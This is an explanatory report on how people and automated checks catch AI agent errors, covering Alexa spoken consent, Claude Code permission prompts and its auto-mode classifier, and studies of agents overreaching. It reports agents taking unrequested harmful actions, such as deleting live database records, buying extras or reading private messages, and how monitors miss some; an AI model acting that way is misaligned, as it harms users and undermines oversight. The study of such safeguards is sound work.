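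The choice of errors matters as much as their number. A wrong day and a wrong fee test different things, so an average of the two results wouldn't describe either one. The company could also compare asking about the return day on its own with reading it back in a list of eight details. It should count corrections made after the "yes" separately, because a caller who rings back an hour later has found an error that the confirmation prompt didn't stop.

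## Spoken permission requests on voice assistants

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, can ask users aloud for permission to share personal data, such as a phone number or location, with apps built by outside developers, known as skills. Users originally had to give this permission in the Alexa phone app, but in 2021 Amazon began to let them give it by voice, a feature it calls voice-forward consent. Like cookie notices, spoken permission requests usually contain no error for users to catch. But researchers have presented the same requests in speech and in writing, which helps to show whether people agree more readily when they hear a request than when they read it.

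### How Alexa asks

Amazon's *Use Voice-Forward Consent in Your Alexa Skill*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a taxi skill named Ride Hailer. The user asks for a ride to the Space Needle, and the skill replies that it needs their name, location and mobile number to find one. A consent program run by Amazon then takes over, asks whether Ride Hailer may have the three details and adds, "You can say 'I approve' or 'no'." After the user says "I approve", the skill resumes, quotes a fare of 15 dollars and asks whether to book, and the user says "yes".

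The user has now given two approvals in one short conversation, the first for data and the second for a purchase. Asking for different words each time is sensible, because in experiments on security warnings, habituation spread less between messages that needed different responses. Alexa also saves the permission and doesn't ask for it again, which spares the user some repetition but means that a hasty "I approve" also covers later rides.

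If the user says nothing for eight seconds, Alexa stops waiting and the skill gets no data. This is safer than implicit confirmation, which treats silence as agreement. In Amazon's example, the skill responds to the timeout by telling the user to grant permission in the phone app and start again. Amazon's *Voice-Forward Consent API Reference* lists other reasons for sending users to the app, such as Alexa failing to recognise the speaker or to verify their identity well enough. For some data, Alexa also asks for a PIN or a one-time password.

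Amazon shows developers how many spoken permission requests users grant and deny, but these counts don't show whether users understood what they were granting. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an on-screen experiment in which about 97% of people who were free to agree to a privacy policy did so, whether or not they had passed a quiz on it.

Voice can make the process easier to finish. Amazon's *How Alexa skill developers can use voice-forward account linking* (2022) describes a related feature that connects a user's Alexa account to their account with another company. Developers who tried it early saw their conversion rate triple. But the old process took eleven steps and required a phone, and the new one is shorter, so the increase doesn't show that people agree more readily to a question they hear than to one they read.

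### Eight seconds and very few details

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, argue that the time limit pressures users to answer before they have thought. The timing of the request adds to this pressure. Ride Hailer asks for data only after the user has opened the skill and named a destination, and refusing will probably end the conversation. Users may agree just to avoid starting again with another skill. The Boston caller is in a similar position, having already spent several minutes on the call when the agent asks "Shall I book it?"

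The researchers also object to how little Alexa tells the user. They estimate that the Ride Hailer exchange takes about 20 seconds, yet Alexa names only the skill and the data it requests. Alexa doesn't say who developed the skill or how to withdraw permission later, which users couldn't do by voice at the time. Alexa and the skill also sound the same, so users may think Amazon vouches for the skill's reasons for requesting their data. A deceptive skill could even imitate Amazon's consent question.

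These arguments come from earlier research and European data protection law, and Seymour and colleagues did not test them on users. Eight seconds is plenty of time to decide whether a taxi company may have your phone number, but far too little to read a privacy policy or find the email that says which day a conference ends.

Including more information in a spoken request would cause its own problems. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), eight experts on privacy, security and voice assistants rated 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. They broadly agreed on seven, including that the consent question should be in a different voice from the skill's, that users should have to give a clear affirmative answer, and that they should be able to withdraw consent by voice. They could not agree on whether Alexa should say aloud who controls the data,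 what the data is for or how long the company will keep it. They considered most of this relevant but doubted that listeners could use so much information. A travel agent's software has the same difficulty with its eight booking details, but it can't leave out the return day.

The experts mostly opposed asking users to renew their consent regularly, because of consent fatigue, and much preferred letting people set general rules in advance. European law makes such rules difficult, since consent has to be specific and informed, and a user can't know in advance which skills will request their location or why.

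Seymour and colleagues also recommend that Alexa stop asking for "permission" when a service can't work without the data. A taxi service needs a pick-up address, so a short notice would be more honest than a question whose only useful answer is "I approve". Voice agents could likewise drop questions that give the caller nothing to decide. Asking "May I look up flights for you?" gets the caller used to saying "yes" shortly before the agent asks whether to book.

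### The same request in text and in speech

Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, tested whether people respond differently to spoken and written permission requests. In their first study, 343 people in Britain considered a request from an imaginary taxi, fitness or recipe app. Some read it and others heard it in a synthetic female voice. Each person got one of three versions, which asked for progressively more. These are the versions for the taxi app:

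| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (besides the pick-up address) | First name | Phone number | Credit card details |
| Purpose | Finding a ride | Also sending special offers | Also any use the company thinks helpful |
| Shared with | Nobody | Other companies in Europe | Other companies worldwide |
| Kept for | This conversation only | 6 months | 10 years |

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how likely they were to accept the request. Ratings fell significantly from each level to the next in both speech and text. At the medium level, people who heard the request were less willing to accept it than people who read it. The differences between speech and text at the other two levels were not statistically reliable.

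The medium level may not be special, however. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen reader would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen listener about 64% of the time at the medium level, 61% at the low level and 55% at the high level (counting ties as half, so 50% means no difference). The gap at the low level was nearly as large and was statistically significant until the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. They suggest that the content at the high level may have been so off-putting that its format hardly mattered.

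This is the opposite of what Holbrook and colleagues found in American surveys, where people agreed slightly more by telephone than in person. But those telephone respondents were talking to a human interviewer, while these listeners heard a recording they had no reason to please. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that spoken requests seemed unfamiliar and gave people less of a sense of control. Some listeners said they wanted the text or a link to more information, and one said the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

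People can be wary of a request without understanding it. Even at the low level, some participants asked how long the company would keep their data, although they had read or heard in the request that the company would delete it after the conversation. Both readers and listeners made this mistake, even though listeners could replay the recording as often as they liked. A caller who hears eight details once is less likely to take them all in.

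### People who do not accept everything

In the second study, Leschanowsky and colleagues played each of 594 people one 18-second request from the fitness app, and each person then clicked "Accept" or "Decline". In the control group, which heard an unaltered recording, 87.3% accepted the low version, 39.7% the medium version and 25% the high version, which asked for the user's medical history.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically agree to whatever a voice assistant asks. People who accept every request would have accepted the high version too, so they made up at most about a quarter of the control group. The true share was probably smaller, since some of that quarter may not have minded sharing their data.

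The other three-quarters would not necessarily catch a wrong booking, because the study measured what people preferred, not whether they could detect an error. There was no correct answer, and participants judged the request against their own feelings about privacy, which they didn't have to look up or remember. The high version also gave them four separate reasons to refuse, and they needed to notice only one. The Boston caller has to notice a single word, "Friday", which sounds no more alarming than "Thursday".

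Refusing was also unusually easy. The app was imaginary, so people who declined didn't lose a service they wanted, whereas a real user who says "no" to Ride Hailer still needs to get to the Space Needle. Participants answered with a button, with no eight-second limit and no assistant waiting for them to speak. Each participant also heard only one request, and the researchers warn that people may become less critical as spoken requests lose their novelty.

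The keenest users of voice agents may not be the most careful. People who said they liked trying out new technology were more likely to accept permission requests, which Leschanowsky and colleagues think may reflect a habit of approving them. Firefox's Linux users, who were probably more technical than average, also clicked past more phishing warnings.

### A faster "Accept"

The second study mainly tested whether a company could influence people's answers by changing how a voice pronounces the options. Every recording ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". The researchers sped up "Decline" by 20% for one group and "Accept" by 20% for another. They expected the slower word to stand out and be chosen more often, so a fast "Decline" should have raised acceptance and a fast "Accept" should have lowered it.

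| Recording | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| Faster "Decline" | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| Faster "Accept" | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

The three recordings did not differ significantly at any level. The largest gap was 16 percentage points, between the unaltered recording and the faster "Accept" at the medium level, and it went against the prediction. The published percentages and test results imply that only 52 people heard the faster "Accept" at that level and that 29 of them accepted, compared with about 21 at the control group's rate.

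Leschanowsky and colleagues then combined the two altered recordings into one group and compared it with the control group across all three levels. In this analysis, people who heard an altered recording were slightly more likely to accept (p = .047). If the alterations had no effect, chance alone would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in 21. The model's estimated acceptance rate for the medium request was about 40% in the control group and about 50% in the combined group.

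That is weak evidence for two reasons. The researchers combined the groups only after their first models suggested that both alterations raised acceptance, and a p-value just under .05 means little when the analysis was chosen after seeing earlier results. The combined result also contradicts the theory behind the experiment, under which the two alterations should have had opposite effects and largely cancelled out. The researchers suggest that any imbalance between the words might make people reflect less and fall back on habit, but they thought of this explanation afterwards and advise caution about the finding. Researchers could test the explanation in a new experiment by making the same prediction in advance.

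"Accept" always came last in the recordings, and listeners sometimes favor the last option they hear. Its position might have raised acceptance overall but can't explain the differences between recordings, because all of them used the same order.

### Voices that people prefer to follow

There is somewhat better evidence that voice quality affects people's choices. In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) asked 101 people to choose the more appealing meal in each of four pairs. For 73 of them, an older synthetic voice described one meal and a more natural voice described the other. These people chose the meal described by the more natural voice significantly more often, a small to medium effect, yet they ranked the presentation lowest of seven possible influences on their choices.

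The participants may have been responding to speed or clarity rather than naturalness. The older voice spoke at 100 words per minute and the newer ones at 150 and 180, and a separate group of 50 people found the older voice harder to understand. Choosing between two meals is also a low-stakes decision, and a caller rarely hears two fares in two different voices. The finding is more relevant to the experts' proposal that Alexa ask for consent in a different voice from the skill's. If that voice sounded much better or worse, it might affect people's answers as well as showing them who was asking.

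*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger effects for female synthetic voices in Mandarin. When the assistant answered factual questions, using an authoritative tone for a false answer raised the share of people who chose it from 22.7% to 77.3%. Only 36 people took part in the main study, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If tone does have such an influence, it should be strongest for details that callers can't check, such as a fare rule. Callers who know they asked for Thursday have a reason to doubt an assistant that says Friday, even if it sounds confident.

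### Slowing down to reveal an error

Changing the pace of the speech might also help people catch mistakes. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 people read short sentences aloud. Google's software transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the result back once. Participants then said whether it matched the original. For example, "I do recommend your book" came back as "I really do command your book group".

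| How the voice read the sentence | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% |
| Always slower | 76% |
| Slower only when the software was unsure | 85% |
| Normal speed, after a beep when the software was unsure | 79% |

Slowing down only for uncertain sentences worked significantly better than slowing down for all of them, but not significantly better than speaking at normal speed. The study therefore doesn't show that selective slowing would improve an ordinary voice agent.

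These figures include correct sentences that people rightly accepted, so they aren't catch rates. When Nowrin and Vertanen asked participants to point out the errors, participants located only 49% of them, and only 2% of the extra words that the software had inserted. Participants knew exactly what the sentence should have been, and 94% of them said that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. RoomLine's callers caught 90% of errors in explicit questions, but those questions usually concerned one detail. A small extra word also matters less than a wrong time, so participants may have ignored some of the extra words.

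A voice agent could signal doubt by saying "Friday" slowly when it isn't sure it heard the day correctly. This wouldn't help callers catch errors the agent was confident about, because it would read those out at normal speed. Callers who learned to treat slow speech as the sign of a problem might even listen less carefully to everything else.

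## Approving commands in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that planted a dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Claude Code works through text on a screen, but its confirmation prompts have the same purpose as a voice agent's "Shall I book it?"

### Why the prompts pile up

Claude Code can read and change files on a user's computer and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. In Manual mode, the usual default until August 2026, it reads files freely but stops for approval before most file edits, commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Fixing one bug may involve changing three files, installing a package and running the tests several times, so a single request can produce a dozen prompts. Anthropic says developers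 face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) points out that they also can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent soon stops to ask again.

Users also need expertise to judge the prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that human approval was workable only because the average user was a developer, who would know, for example, that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. Even so, users developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can change project files but can't reach the network by default. The agent could do most of its work there without asking, which cut prompts by 84%.

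The company didn't expect users of Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, to judge shell commands. It ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, so a bad command could damage only the files the user had shared. A caller who doesn't know the fare rules needs the same kind of protection.

Many programmers found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts.

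### Why users reject plans more often than commands

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who looked only for danger would approve 99.9% of commands. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 in 1,000, and at least 29 of those 30 are safe. Some of these refusals will still be sensible, since a developer may refuse a safe command that wastes time. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

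Approval rates also don't measure any checking that happens later. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to watch for signs that it has gone wrong instead of judging each step. This works only if they notice in time, which a caller can't do when a voice agent buys a ticket in a single step.

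Claude Code can research a task and propose a plan before it edits anything. Users treat these plans very differently from commands, and reject 39% of them. The option they choose is labelled "No, keep planning", and they then tell the agent what to change. Many rejections are therefore probably requests for revisions, like a caller saying "Good, but can I have a window seat?"

Developers probably review plans more carefully than commands. They see one plan for a whole task instead of a prompt at every step, and they can compare it with what they wanted without decoding a shell command. Changing a plan is also easy because the agent hasn't done the work yet. However, plans may need changing more often, in which case users would reject more of them even if they reviewed plans and commands equally carefully.

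Users who engage with a plan don't necessarily judge it independently either. In an experiment from Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 professional analysts followed an AI coding agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew the work only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it never ran anything dangerous.

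Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model (a classifier) decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
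| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through. Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

That gain is smaller than the testers' catch rate would suggest. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or 16 of them, but they refused about 5%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the human check added least where the classifier failed.

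Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to spot. The decline resembles habituation to browser warnings, though after 50 harmless commands a tester might reasonably have expected the next one to be harmless. And testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest from the start.

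Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software.

### How far to trust the result

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted a file. Like participants in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, they may have felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Some may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, but developers protecting their own work would probably still catch more than 13.6%. They would have to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier.

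Planting only one command per person is a smaller problem. With 1,053 testers, the average is accurate to within about two percentage points, and errors were too rare for anyone to learn to expect them. But one command per person isn't enough to tell whether about one tester in seven checks every command or every tester checks about one command in seven. A company could find careful people to handle the riskiest approvals only in the first case.

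The experiment also leaves out the false refusal rate, but separate tests suggest the classifier doesn't achieve its catch rate by blocking nearly everything. In March, Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases of overreach, in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. It missed 17% of 52 such actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic found some of these cases because an employee had refused the action, so they can't be used to estimate how often people catch overreach for comparison.

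The classifier works in two stages. In the same March tests, a fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of real dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags. It removes most of the false alarms, so people are interrupted less often, but it also lets through some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate to 17%.

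A more serious concern is that Anthropic was evaluating its own replacement for the prompts and had commercial reasons to want it to succeed. Anthropic says business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

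This conflict of interest affects the two results differently. Choosing commands that suited the classifier could have inflated its 89% without lowering the testers' 13.6%. The testers' figure would be too low if the sessions encouraged fast clicking, for instance by paying people to finish a task. An outside team could check both results by repeating the experiment on developers' own projects.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

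These users weren't randomly assigned to either method, and some may have kept manual approval for work where a bad command does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. The comparison is still useful because it involves people's own projects, and it gives no sign that manual approval protects them better.

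### Replacing the prompts with an automated check

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By December, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code also started in auto mode on other plans in up-to-date versions of the software, according to Anthropic's updated *Choose a permission mode*.

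In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. A person answering a confirmation prompt often has to decide based only on the agent's explanation.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue without interrupting the user, but it sometimes asks for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Users therefore see fewer questions, and those are more likely to involve a real problem. The experiment didn't test whether people answer these rarer questions more carefully.

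Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers or staff are using. The testers in the experiment caught very little, but they met a dangerous command without warning during routine work, whereas a developer who sits down to review one change to a live database knows why it needs attention. The experiment doesn't show how well that kind of review works, and the advice would be hard to follow if it meant reading hundreds of commands.

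### From shell commands to spoken bookings

The dangerous command was on the screen in front of the testers, so they didn't have to remember it, but 86% still approved it. Texting callers a booking summary may therefore not be enough.

The 13.6% figure doesn't predict how callers would do, however. Reading a shell command takes training, but anyone who knows they asked for Thursday can recognise that Friday is wrong. RoomLine's callers caught 90% of errors in explicit questions. But a wrong return day sounds harmless, whereas a destructive command should alarm a developer whatever they had asked for.

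A booking call is also too short for 50 confirmations. Someone who lets a voice agent handle everyday emails and purchases could reach that number within weeks, but in Vance and colleagues' experiments, attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight. The drop from 17% to 5% is a reason to test regular users as well as new ones, but it doesn't show how far regular users' attention will fall.

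The automated check may be more useful to voice agents than the figures. Before the agent asks for a "yes", a separate model could compare the caller's words with the request the agent is about to send. If the transcript has "Thursday" and the request has "Friday", the software can stop the booking without relying on the caller to notice. It could also look up the airline's current terms and flag a 99-dollar change fee if the caller had asked for free changes.

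Such a check would miss errors in the transcript. Claude Code's users normally type their instructions, so the classifier can read exactly what they wrote. But if a voice agent's speech recognition turns "Thursday" into "Friday", the transcript and the booking will match, and the check will approve the wrong day. Asking the user an open question about the return day would still be worth the time.

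Vague requests would be difficult too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one incident that auto mode should block, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A caller with two appointments who says "cancel my appointment" creates the same problem, so the agent should ask, "The dentist on Monday or the eye test on Wednesday?"

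## Approving an assistant's emails, purchases and web tasks

Unlike a shell command, "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" is easy for almost anyone to understand. If technical language was the main reason testers approved planted dangerous commands in Claude Code, people should catch far more dangerous actions when an email, shopping and travel assistant describes each one in everyday words.

Users want an assistant to ask before it sends an email for them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for five everyday tasks. When the task was to email a professor, the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their wish to be asked first at 4.65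 for the email and at less than 3 for each of the other tasks. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused for a review. But the students never saw a confirmation prompt, so the study can't show whether they would have caught a mistake with one.

### Seven actions nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of asking on 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 belonged to the day's task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

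One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged in advance, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The assistant then consulted them only for actions they had set to "ask".

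| Who decided | Overreach approved when asked | The same, without the call to the airport |
|---|---|---|
| People asked about every action | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 66 of 204 (32.4%) |
| People asked about flagged actions | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 105 of 264 (39.8%) |
| People who set their own rules | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 102 of 168 (60.7%) |

The last column leaves out one action because its label is doubtful. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the user's flight, which Yan counted as overreach because the task didn't mention a call. Approval ranged from 84% to 100% across the groups. The call was free and helped with the trip, so most of them were probably accepting a useful offer. Removing this action lowers the approval rates by six to eight percentage points and leaves the gaps between the groups about the same.

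The same objection applies to other labels. Someone who hears about 12-dollar insurance may decide they want it, which makes their "yes" a new request instead of a lapse. About a third of the people asked every time let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. This is harder to explain, though they may not have cared because the timesheet was imaginary.

Without the airport call, the people asked about every action had a catch rate of about 68%, far higher than the 13.6% in the Claude Code experiment. They also approved 94% of the actions the task required, so they weren't refusing everything. The everyday wording may have helped, and so may the higher frequency of errors. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study, while testers in the Claude Code experiment saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

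Lack of expertise can't explain most of the remaining approvals. Each prompt stated the action plainly, with the amount or the recipient, and participants had read the goals for the day. They didn't need to know anything about airlines to see that a lounge pass wasn't one of those goals. But participants had to remember a request that Yan had written, so callers should do better on a return day they chose themselves.

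### Rules that hand the decision back

Standing rules are meant to spare people from judging each case, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. They chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones. They couldn't have known that in advance, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. When the assistant asked them about actions that overreached, they approved two-thirds of them.

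A small part of the gap arises because people who chose "never" for private information didn't see those prompts, which left less wary people to answer them. A gap remains when all the overreach in the rules group is counted, including everything the rules blocked or allowed automatically. On that count, 148 of 245 actions (60.4%) went ahead, compared with 40.3% for people asked every time. Haste doesn't explain the gap either, because the rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the people asked every time spent about eight. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's data can't test this.

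The two groups may also have differed from the start. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group. These late recruits didn't create the result, because among the 94 people from the random stage, the rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people asked every time (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). However, the random stage produced groups of 34, 44 and only 16, which is very unlikely if each group had an equal chance of being chosen. More people may have given up on the version with rules, and those who finished it may have been unusually patient or agreeable.

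Yan also recorded participants' own views, which are a better standard for judging errors than the label "overreach". Before the simulated day, participants read short examples and said whether an assistant should do each thing automatically, ask first or never do it. In the rules group, 56 of the later prompts proposed a kind of action that the same person had said an assistant should never do. People approved 24 of them (43%). They approved 78 of the other 112 prompts that had a matching example (70%), so their earlier views did influence them. Some may have changed their minds once they heard the details, but an agent that treats the latest "yes" as the user's settled preference will often act against what the user said ten minutes earlier.

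The Claude Code experiment left open whether people answer more carefully when software asks them less often and mostly about real problems. The group with model screening helps answer this. Seven of the ten prompts in this group concerned overreach, and people knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They took about 12 seconds over each prompt, one and a half times as long as people who were asked every time, but approved slightly more of the overreach. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that fewer, better-chosen questions made anyone stricter.

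People in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. A company that surveys its customers about a voice agent's confirmations could get equally good scores for a design that stops 40% of overreach and one that stops 60%.

A travel agent's software should ask callers for rules that decide purchases in advance, such as "Never add extras," which lets it decline the insurance and the lounge pass without asking. A rule like "Ask me about extras" only postpones the decision to the end of the call, when the caller wants to hang up.

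### Details that people know but don't think about

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, separated what people knew from what they thought to check. They asked 300 people in the United States to imagine a situation, such as answering their mother's question about work, and write a message. Participants then saw an AI agent's draft of the same message, which revealed sensitive details such as confidential business information. Before the survey mentioned privacy, participants said whether they preferred their own message, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good.

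Nearly half of participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's draft to their own or liked both. They then saw a list of the sensitive details and rated how harmful it would be to reveal each one. The messages participants had written themselves revealed, on average, 15.7% of the details they rated harmful. That share would have risen to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's draft.

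These participants had read the draft and could recognise a harmful detail when asked about it, but most judged the message on other grounds, such as its tone. Only 28% both chose their own version and gave privacy as a reason. Telling the others more about the draft would have done little, but asking "Is there something in here your mother shouldn't know?" might have helped. Likewise, the Boston caller who has been waiting to hear the price may judge the whole booking by it.

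The size of the effect is uncertain. Asking people about harm may have made some details seem worse, and people choosing between two drafts couldn't delete a sentence, as they could in an email program. The researchers also picked situations in which the agent's draft revealed every sensitive detail, so the study doesn't show how often agents do this.

### Adding the missing information

Sometimes the prompt leaves out the fact that makes an action wrong. Suppose a caller tells a travel agency's voice agent to keep a trip under 400 dollars. A flight for 318 dollars and a hotel for 120 are each within the limit, but together they exceed it. If the agent asks "Shall I book the hotel for 120 dollars?", the question describes the booking correctly but omits the total, so it gives the caller no reason to object.

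*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much supplying such facts helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each decided on 12 requests from an AI agent, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, online documents, and purchasing. Half were legitimate, and the other half went against the user's instructions, either obviously or only in combination with earlier steps.

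Each of the four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different screen. The first, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier step in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence, linking the relevant steps and stating their combined effect in a sentence, without saying whether this broke the instruction.

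| Screen | Wrong requests approved | Correct requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 76% with the last screen, and most of the gain came from supplying facts. The full history added the user's instruction and the earlier steps together, so their separate effects are unknown. This matters for speech because repeating an instruction ("You wanted to stay under 400 dollars") takes a few seconds, while reciting a dozen steps takes far longer.

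After adjusting for task type and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising the same facts better lowered wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may not have helped. It also seemed to save people about five seconds per decision. When requests were wrong because of a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

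The extra information also made people refuse more of the correct requests. If a travel company got the same results with an agent that makes 30 errors in every 1,000 bookings, callers using the best screen would refuse about nine more wrong bookings than callers using the plain prompt, and about 57 more correct ones. That could still be worthwhile, since a caller who refuses a correct booking usually loses only a minute or two.

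Real customers would probably refuse fewer requests, both correct and wrong, because half of the requests in this experiment were wrong, which would make anyone suspicious. Other tests of review screens have the same weakness. *HANSEL* (2026), for example, had 14 people check a web agent's answers to eight tasks, four of which were wrong. Hossain and colleagues also didn't register their planned analysis in advance, so the exact percentages need to be confirmed with more people and rarer errors.

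A voice agent couldn't deliver this much information aloud. At 150 words a minute, it speaks about 80 words in 33 seconds, and the caller still needs time to think. Volunteers who saw the full history also found the work much more demanding than those who saw the plain prompt did, and callers would have to do that work from memory.

Software can search a long history more easily than a person can. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each piece of information came from and compares the effect of a proposed action with the user's instruction. In a separate test on scripted cases with complete records and no human reviewers, it flagged 107 of 120 wrong actions (89%) and raised false alarms on five of 120 correct ones. When part of the record was missing, it caught 51 of the 80 harder cases, down from 69. A voice agent that passes a booking to an airline, a hotel and a payment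 company may also lack a complete record.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The participants had more time and better tools than any caller has.

In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer. Similarly, a caller who realises that an agent is guessing at a change fee still doesn't know the actual fee.

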